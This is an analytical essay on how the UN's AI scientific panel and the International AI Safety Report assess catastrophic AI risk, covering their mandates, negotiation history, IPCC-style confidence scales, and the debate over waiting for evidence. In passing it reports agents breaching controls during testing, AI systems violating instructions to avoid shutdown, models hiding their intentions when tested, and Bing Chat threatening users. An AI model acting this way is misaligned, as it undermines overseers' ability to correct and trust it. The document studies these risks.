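# Evidence-based assessment of catastrophic AI risk under international agreements

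## The international texts that ask for an assessment, and the bodies that write it

An evidence-based assessment of catastrophic AI risk uses research, tests and past incidents to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause harm on a very large scale, and how severe that harm would be. The scenarios include a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, and an autonomous system that people can no longer stop. No such catastrophe has happened, so assessors have no past cases to count.

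Governments have asked for assessments of AI's risks. In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to their Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts published a first report in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is an older, parallel effort that originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England.

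Both groups write mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Software that only reads mammograms is task-specific AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change every few months. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Researchers compare models using standardised tests called benchmarks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. When scores are near the maximum, a benchmark is of little use for distinguishing between strong models.

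### Paragraph 56(a) and where it came from

In paragraph 56(a) of the Compact, as reproduced by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, member states undertake to set up the Panel as a multidisciplinary body "with balanced geographic representation" and "to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The paragraph does not define "evidence-based". The Panel is to work by "drawing on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". Paragraph 56(b) adds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), where governments and other interested parties meet. The member states left everything else to later negotiation, including who would sit on the Panel and who would choose them.

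The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that began work in October 2023, proposed such a panel. In Recommendation 1, its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended a panel with a busier programme than the one that was created. Its members would write an annual report on "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties", marking where scientists agreed and where they needed to do more research. They would also write quarterly digests on AI and the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks.

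The Compact's list has impacts in place of the capabilities and uncertainties on the Advisory Body's list. Leaving out uncertainties matters for harms without precedent, because much of what an honest assessor has to report about them is what nobody yet knows. In practice, the Panel covers uncertainties anyway. Its July report describes its role as documenting evidence, consensus and disagreement, and the gaps in knowledge that most urgently need filling.

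The Advisory Body considered older institutions as models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, and advised against copying any of them. It did adopt one of their practices, in that the new panel "would not necessarily conduct its own research" but would collect, condense and explain the research of others. This fits poorly with the Advisory Body's reason for wanting a panel. Fundamental AI research had moved into private companies, partly because of the cost of computing power, and the members hoped that a UN panel would reduce the imbalance of information between those companies and everyone else. They hoped companies would share more, but otherwise left fairly open how a panel that only reads what others publish would reduce that imbalance.

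### What the Assembly ordered in resolution 79/325

Member states took eleven months to set up the Panel that the sentence called for. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the text of the resolution, has a preamble that limits the Panel to non-military AI, followed by twelve operative paragraphs.

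Paragraph 1(a) mandates the Panel "to issue evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must produce one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts may therefore tell governments that a certain safeguard often fails, or what happened in countries that made companies report incidents, but they may not tell governments to require such reporting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the Panel is not a regulator and will neither set rules nor enforce standards.

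"Assessment" can refer to two activities. A synthesis assessment reviews what existing research shows about AI in general, while a system assessment examines one AI system and the risks it poses. The Assembly chose the first by specifying "existing research".

An example from 2025 shows the difference between system assessment and synthesis. Several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Each company was carrying out a system assessment, testing a particular model to make a decision about it. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesised the evidence by reporting this pattern alongside other research on biological risk. Readers can learn from it that concern about such models has grown, but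 not whether the model due out next month is safe to release. Synthesis mostly depends on system assessment rather than the reverse, because people who write a synthesis can be no better informed than the system assessments they can obtain.

The Assembly asked the Panel only for synthesis. The twelve paragraphs do not empower it to test a model or oblige any company or government to show it anything. Its members may form working groups and "consult informally with external experts", which is the closest the text comes to a power of investigation. The text also sets aside no money for testing frontier models. The Secretary-General is to provide a secretariat "within existing resources", and donors may add voluntary contributions.

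According to the Panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Its July report includes a passage headed "Urgent need for independent evidence-based assessment of artificial intelligence systems". One reason the Panel gives there is that leading developers now hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but define those thresholds themselves, with no external verification. The Panel is surely right about the need, but only a system assessment by someone outside the company would meet it, and the Panel has no mandate to carry one out.

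The Secretary-General issues an open call for Panel members and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue once a year.

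Candidates must disclose all financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and those the Assembly appoints must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it set no rule for when a member should stand aside.

The UN resolution creating the AI Panel also set no rules for drafting, reviewing or settling disputes. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, blames political expediency. He recounts that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers. The Panel, by contrast, has to write its own rules. One advantage of this arrangement is that no government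 can strike out a sentence it dislikes, and according to the Panel's FAQ, its findings need no approval from the UN either. But outsiders can judge the Panel's procedures only if the Panel publishes them, which the British representative asked it to do when the General Assembly appointed the members.

### How the wording changed in negotiation

The zero draft of 19 March 2025 did not yet limit the Panel to existing research. It asked the Panel to provide "evidence-based scientific assessments of the opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) took that wording as its starting point. The draft also had the Panel "undertaking analysis" and gave an expert committee the task of defining research areas. The International Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, asked for a clear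 statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research" (ICC, 2025).

The first revision of the draft resolution, of 15 May, gave the Panel the task of synthesising and analysing existing research and no longer listed capabilities among its subjects, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Advisory Body had leaned in the same direction a year earlier, so business lobbying does not fully explain the change.

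In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, which the negotiators received on 4 June, the Panel is to "issue scientific assessments". The third revision, of 24 June, changed this to "issue evidence-based scientific assessments", and the final text kept that wording. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the main changes between the two versions but does not mention this one.

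The gap does not support strong conclusions. Even the second revision required the Panel to follow principles of "scientific credibility and rigor", and it is hard to picture a scientific assessment without evidence. The June correction brought the mandate back into line with paragraph 56(a) but did not define the term.

Another edit from the same weeks was more consequential. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The third required disclosure but dropped the three adjectives.

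The harder disputes were over who would choose the experts. The zero draft proposed a committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly. The first revision replaced both with a single panel of 40 and an independent committee to select it. The second revision dropped the selection committee and had the Secretary-General put a closed list to the Assembly. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a civil-society commentary from mid-June, called this a "clear regression" and reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the draft. Oweke recalls that the developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel, which the richer countries fervently opposed. There was wide agreement on keeping the large technology companies at a distance.

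### The members, the first report and the timetable

The consensus of August 2025 did not hold when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In the UN (2026) record of the meeting, the American representative objects to the Panel "as currently constituted" and calls it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

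The vote did not change the Panel's legal position, but the objection may make its work harder in practice. The Panel cannot compel disclosure, so it depends on the goodwill of companies and governments where the frontier models are. According to the Panel's figures, about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025.

The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, were selected from more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Most of the others are university researchers in computer science, with some specialists in ethics, health or children's rights.

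Oweke counts four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also lists Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Ukraine abstained because of his appointment, and its representative spoke of a potential conflict of interest.

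Employees of AI developers bring knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, so their presence on the Panel is defensible. But it makes disclosure more important, and the Panel has been slow to disclose. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, looked in July for declarations of the members' interests and found none. They found the names of the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but no amounts or conditions. They add that this is not evidence of capture. Still, the Assembly had called for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names only partly meets that request.

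The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after that first meeting, and labelled it preliminary. It sorts its findings into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
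- management, governance and reliability

The Panel's report has no separate domain for catastrophic risk. In the executive summary, the Panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also describes the evidence dilemma, the problem that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. The range of subjects follows from the mandate, which UN Secretary-General Guterres called "intentionally broad" at the Panel's first meeting (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

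A disclaimer states that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member need endorse every point. This is a sensible way to get 40 people to sign one document in four months, but readers cannot tell whether a given sentence about loss of control has the support of nearly all members or only a comfortable majority. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has smoothed over disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. That duty appears in the Panel's account of its own role, not in the resolution, but the criticism still holds because the Panel accepted the standard and has not yet met it.

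They also complain that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or sources close to them. This reliance is hard to avoid because the Panel may only synthesise existing evidence, but it could say more about how it corrects for possible bias.

Governments discussed the report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish briefs faster than annual reports. It issued its first brief in September, on a breach by AI agents being tested at OpenAI, and announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's web page for its *Preliminary Report*. It should be fuller, according to *UN report sees enormous potential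 benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

The co-chairs of that second Dialogue will then consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, to inform the high-level review of the Compact. The review falls in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. At the review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. Panel members serve until February 2029, so the Assembly could rewrite or end the mandate while they are still in office.

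### The Safety Report

Work on the Safety Report began more than two years before the Assembly appointed the Panel. The governments at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, and Bengio has chaired the work from the beginning. An interim version was already out when the Advisory Body wrote its recommendations, and the Advisory Body named it among the efforts a UN panel should build on. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, the month the Panel was appointed.

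Bengio and colleagues work under different rules. A team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, drafts the text, and the Chair has final responsibility for it. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They all comment on the draft, but the writers decide what to change. The second edition lists China and the United Kingdom among the nominating countries, but not the United States. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests models, and at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

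The Safety Report has a narrower base of authority than the Panel, since its mandate comes from a summit of invited governments rather than the whole UN membership, but its review procedure is better documented. Its scope is also deliberately narrower. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well. The writers dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they said this was partly to complement the Panel. They sort these risks into malicious use (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on work and on human autonomy). The Safety Report therefore covers catastrophic risk more fully and in more detail than the Panel's report does.

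The Safety Report and the Panel's report are both synthesis assessments, and neither recommends policies. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two reports about a danger as two independent findings.

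## What makes an assessment evidence-based

The UN texts leave "evidence-based" undefined, and conventions differ between fields. In medicine, evidence mostly means clinical trials and observations of patients, whereas economists also accept theory and forecasts. Researchers on AI risk have no settled convention, so the practical way to define the term is by what careful reviewers in other fields produce:

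- a stated question, narrow enough that the answer could turn out to be wrong ("Does this model raise a novice's success rate at this laboratory task?" rather than "Is AI dangerous?")
- a search for studies that another team could repeat
- a grade for the quality of each source, so that a company's post about its own product counts for less than an independent replication
- an account of where researchers disagree, and why
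- a stated level of confidence in each finding, with the grounds for it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI meets some of these requirements. Its July report handles disagreement among economists well. The forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation, and the Panel explains which assumptions account for the difference. But the main text has no search protocol, no grading of sources and no confidence scale, and the reference list doesn't distinguish company announcements from journal articles. These gaps are partly due to haste, as co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 July 2026.

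An assessment needs good sources that also support its claims. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests checking this by asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is the science benchmark GPQA. A high score shows only that a model picks the right answers to hard science questions, although the Panel calls GPQA a test of "PhD-level scientific reasoning". AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are better evidence of reasoning, because contestants have to write out proofs.

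"Evidence-based" is a weaker term than "proven". An assessor who writes that only three small studies address a danger, and that their results conflict, has made an evidence-based statement without proving anything. It also differs from "agreed by experts", since experts can agree on something that hardly anyone has studied. Officials sometimes blur these distinctions. On the United Nations web page for the July report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, describes the inequalities it covers as "independently verified", although the Panel reviewed other people's research and did not verify it.

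### Evidence about a harm that has not happened

Assessors can study the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, although nobody can run a controlled experiment that causes one. The table ranks the available kinds of evidence by how hard it is for an assessor to interpret each kind to fit a preferred answer.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
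| Controlled experiment | Novices attempt a task, half of them with an AI model and half with a search engine | AI makes a difference to this step | The other steps, and conditions outside the laboratory |
| Observed precursor | The 2026 breach by AI agents under test at OpenAI | This step can happen in practice | How often it happens, and whether worse would follow |
| Mechanism | An agent can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist | The harm is possible under stated conditions | When, and how likely |
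| Analogy | Accidents in spaceflight or nuclear power | Which patterns of failure to look for | Whether AI is similar in the way that matters |
| Expert judgment | A survey of researchers | The range of informed opinion | Whether that opinion is right |

Controlled experiments come first because they can overturn what casual observation suggests. The Panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but underperformed in a later assessment. Their practice work alone would have suggested that the chatbot was teaching them mathematics. Experiments on dangerous abilities can also isolate single steps, but their results are hard to generalise beyond the laboratory. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that, in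 one systematic study, many standardised tests that were supposed to measure harmlessness mostly tracked models' general capability.

Precursors and a known mechanism can show that a harm is possible, but not reliably when it will occur. In January 1992, NASA scientists measured greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone, above the Arctic. Because they understood the chemistry, they warned in February that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. One did form in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11, with ozone losses comparable to those of some years in Antarctica. AI researchers are in a weaker position because they have no theory of how AI agents behave that is nearly as good as the chemistry of ozone.

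Analogies are weaker because their conclusions depend so much on which case is chosen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and whose record had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. That is a fair reason not to be reassured by a period without accidents. But a critic can cite technologies that people feared and that turned out fine, and neither set of examples shows which group AI belongs to.

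Expert judgment comes last because it contains no new observation, but every assessor needs it to decide how far a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. Bengio said at the launch that economists who reach different conclusions about AI typically do so because they expect it to have different capabilities in the future. An average of their forecasts would hide this difference in their assumptions.

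The ranking doesn't measure relevance, so a precise experiment on a trivial step may be less useful to a government than a sound argument about the whole chain of steps. The case for a danger is strongest when different kinds of evidence support it. For example, researchers had described a mechanism for resistance to shutdown, and AI systems have since violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down.

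### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC has spent decades working out how to report findings that vary in strength. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales that measure different things.

*Confidence* is a judgment about how well founded a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean "80%".

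*Likelihood* is a probability in words. It can come from statistics, models or a survey of expert views.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A weather forecaster can be highly confident that rain tomorrow is unlikely, because she knows a lot and what she knows points to a low probability. Someone who knows nothing about the weather should not call rain "about as likely as not", and Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using the term to express ignorance. Authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If they barely understand the processes, they should rate only the evidence and the agreement, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement", without assigning a confidence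 level.

Three of the other rules matter for catastrophic risk. Authors should report on the tails, the improbable but very severe outcomes, using words if they have no numbers. If one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. They should also write a traceable account, a passage that shows how they got from the studies to the rating.

IPCC author teams have combined the scales inconsistently, and readers tend to interpret words like "unlikely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. For most AI catastrophes, assessors don't know enough to use the likelihood scale. But the ratings for evidence and agreement alone would have improved the Panel's report, as one of its best-known findings shows.

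In the executive summary, the Panel writes: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." It adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. Both statements are true. But the absence of a guarantee is compatible with agents that disobey once in ten million tasks and with agents that disobey every afternoon. With the climate panel's terms, an assessor could have separated four claims (the ratings here are only illustrations):

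- No known method guarantees that an agent will follow its instructions (robust evidence, high agreement).
- Agents have violated instructions in laboratory tests (robust evidence, high agreement).
- Agents violate instructions often enough in ordinary use to cause serious harm (limited evidence, medium agreement).
- Such violations will lead to a loss of control on a catastrophic scale (limited evidence, low agreement).

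The Panel's sentence covers only the first two, but its wording suggests the fourth. The news outlet Rudaw reported the finding as a warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI "will remain under human control". An agent that deletes a file against orders has violated an instruction, but its users are still in control.

The Panel gives seven examples of areas in which its members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets and biological misuse by non-state actors. Loss of control is not among them, but because the list is not exhaustive, a reader cannot tell whether the members are confident about loss of control or left it out.

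### The evidence dilemma and the argument for waiting

Governments have to decide what to do while most of the evidence is of this limited kind, a position Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. The Panel's executive summary mentions only the second danger. Elsewhere the Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists better tests, research into the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. These would shorten the delay, but governments would still have to make decisions before the results come in.

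Even a quick study of AI describes systems that are well out of date when it appears. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. The Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows to between three and eight times its starting value in a year.

Many people conclude that governments should hold off. The argument became prominent in 2024 in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described the subtext of such appeals at the time: there is no evidence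 yet that models pose catastrophic risks, so policy should leave those risks alone until people know more. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Policy should follow evidence.
2. There is no direct evidence of an AI catastrophe.
3. So governments should wait.

Most people accept that lawmakers should use the best available evidence and revise policy when that evidence changes. The argument for delaying policy needs a stronger principle, that lawmakers may act only after someone has observed the harm. Under that principle, no government could prevent the first disaster of a new kind. A nuclear regulator, for example, would have to wait for a meltdown before requiring a containment building.

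Very little follows from the lack of direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. Absence of harm is reassuring only if harm would probably have shown up by now. If the risk of a catastrophe had been 1% a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the probability of four years without one would have been about 96%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. An observer could hardly tell these two cases apart from the record. If the danger comes from abilities that models are only now acquiring, the years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety. Considering only direct evidence also excludes experiments and precursors, which are the only evidence anyone could have before a catastrophe.

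Concluding from this that we should wait requires two further assumptions. One is that waiting produces evidence. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may end up in court. Companies also shape the public research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

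Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is the reason to have process rules, because these produce the missing information. Their list of 15 measures includes registration of frontier models, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

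This is a good answer to the argument for waiting, and the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The main academic article that Casper and colleagues criticize is a 2024 piece by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. But Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures and set goals too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met.

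Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to spread doubt. They print a 1965 statement to Congress on smoking, a 1990 text against climate action and the 2024 letter on SB 1047 with the names removed, and ask readers to guess which is which. The comparison is persuasive but proves little, because people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words. An essay in Asterisk makes a sounder case for early action, also from climate policy, by arguing that uncertainty about how bad the damage will be is itself a reason to hedge.

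### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics raise the serious objection that no evidence could refute some of the claims about catastrophe. If a model misbehaves in a test, worried researchers count this as proof of danger, but if it behaves well, they say that it recognised the test and hid its intentions. A forecast of disaster "within twenty years" can't be refuted either if the forecaster renews it every year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions against. If lawmakers accept claims that can't be refuted, they can't tell a real danger from an imaginary one, since anybody can imagine a catastrophe for any technology.

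Models sometimes recognise tests, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, but a claim of risk that no result could count against is not empirical. Assessors should break the scenario into steps and say in advance which observation would count against each. For example, if novices with a model do no better at a laboratory task than novices with a search engine, the estimate of biological risk from that model should fall. An assessor who can't name any such observation should label the claim as conjecture. Sceptics should likewise name evidence that would change their minds and could be found before a catastrophe, because direct evidence of one would come too late to be useful.

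The other objection is that precautionary rules are often premature and too restrictive, and likely to block benefits that AI could bring. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* summarises this view before disputing it. Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Several proposals apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, but Casper and colleagues accept that this is a poor proxy for danger. Once a rule is in force, officials and companies organise themselves around it, and large firms can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, adds that lawmakers should first know the marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems.

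Assessors should adopt the point about marginal risk, since a model that only repeats what a library offers adds little danger. The point about the downsides of regulation is harder to settle. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", which is plausible for a few very large developers, but they give no figures. Restrictive rules could have large downsides, and whether to accept them before better evidence arrives depends on quantities that assessors can at least specify.

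### When a year's wait is worth it

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a government is considering restricting a class of models that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the models are dangerous, the restriction would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $100 billion a year. The restriction costs $5 billion a year in lost benefits. A one-year study will show whether the models are dangerous.

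If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first year. It then has a 10% chance of learning that the danger is real and adopting the rule for the remaining nine years of the decade, for a net gain of $95 billion a year. The expected value of waiting is 0.1 × 9 × 95, or $85.5 billion. If the government adopts the rule now, the first year brings an expected benefit of $10 billion at a cost of $5 billion. The expected value of the remaining years depends on whether the government can repeal the rule if the study finds no danger.

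| Expected gain over ten years, in billions of dollars | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government can repeal the rule after a year | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| The rule stays for all ten years | 50 | 85.5 |

Waiting loses $5 billion if the rule is easy to repeal, but gains $35.5 billion if nobody can repeal it, because the government avoids paying for nine years of a restriction it probably doesn't need. In this example, the sceptics' worry about entrenched rules therefore outweighs the danger of a year without protection.

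The result depends on the inputs. If the chance of danger is below 5%, waiting is better even when repeal is easy. If the study settled nothing, the government would adopt the permanent rule a year late and end up with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. When the rule is permanent, waiting is better only if the study has at least a 12% chance of settling the question, which it may not have if companies withhold the data. A law that expires unless parliament renews it makes early action cheaper, and so does an "if-then" commitment, which fixes in advance what must happen if a test gives a certain result. The example does not work for extinction, which no one can sensibly value at $10 trillion.

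### What a consensus rule does to the findings

Calculations like this one need honest inputs from assessors, including for improbable, very bad outcomes. How a group agrees on its text affects whether it supplies them. The National reported that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. At the launch, Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". The second phrase overstates the agreement, since the Panel's disclaimer does not commit any member to every point.

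The rule makes the report harder to dismiss. People from 37 countries wrote it, so a government that dislikes a finding can't easily attribute it to one nation or school of thought. Ressa said that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it describes without prescribing, and that a text its writers had visibly fought over would have been less usable.

Evidence-based assessments may understate risk. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared IPCC projections with what later happened and found that most of the errors were underestimates. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the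 atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and think it arises because scientists require more evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones.

Brysse and colleagues' most instructive case is the IPCC report of 2007. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC scientists who estimated sea-level rise considered several responses, including giving a range of rough estimates or stating that their figure was a probable lower bound. They instead assumed that the ice would keep flowing at a roughly constant rate, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the IPCC scientists told Brysse and colleagues that their decision was the best one possible at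 the time, and it may have been. But a reader who saw only the range would not have known that it left out the most worrying process.

Fear of ridicule also pushes scientists to understate risks. After NASA warned of an Arctic ozone hole in 1992 and none appeared, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about the climate had been more pessimistic than those in recent IPCC reports.

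The evidence for this bias is decent but limited. Brysse and colleagues looked at a small selection of projections, and the IPCC's first report erred the other way by predicting more warming than occurred. In a review for Science Feedback, the climate scientist Alexis Berg rejects the stronger claim that his field badly underestimated climate change, and says its projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. It is also unclear whether the bias carries over to AI. The Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted, which hints that it does. But some AI researchers have built careers on dramatic claims, in both directions, and an AI assessment may attract them.

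Consensus may make the Panel's report vague more than understated. Forty people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can all sign its sentence that there are no guarantees, because that sentence doesn't mention a probability. The Safety Report avoids this pressure because its writers don't have to satisfy every reviewer. As a result, it has a weaker claim to speak for the field, and it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including the Chair.

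A panel can keep its consensus rule and still report that some members hold stronger views than the agreed text. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them. The Panel could do this for findings on risks such as loss of control, and publish the distribution of the 40 answers next to the agreed sentence. Governments would then see how many members wanted stronger wording.

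## How impact, risk and opportunity differ, and whether one assessment can weigh all three

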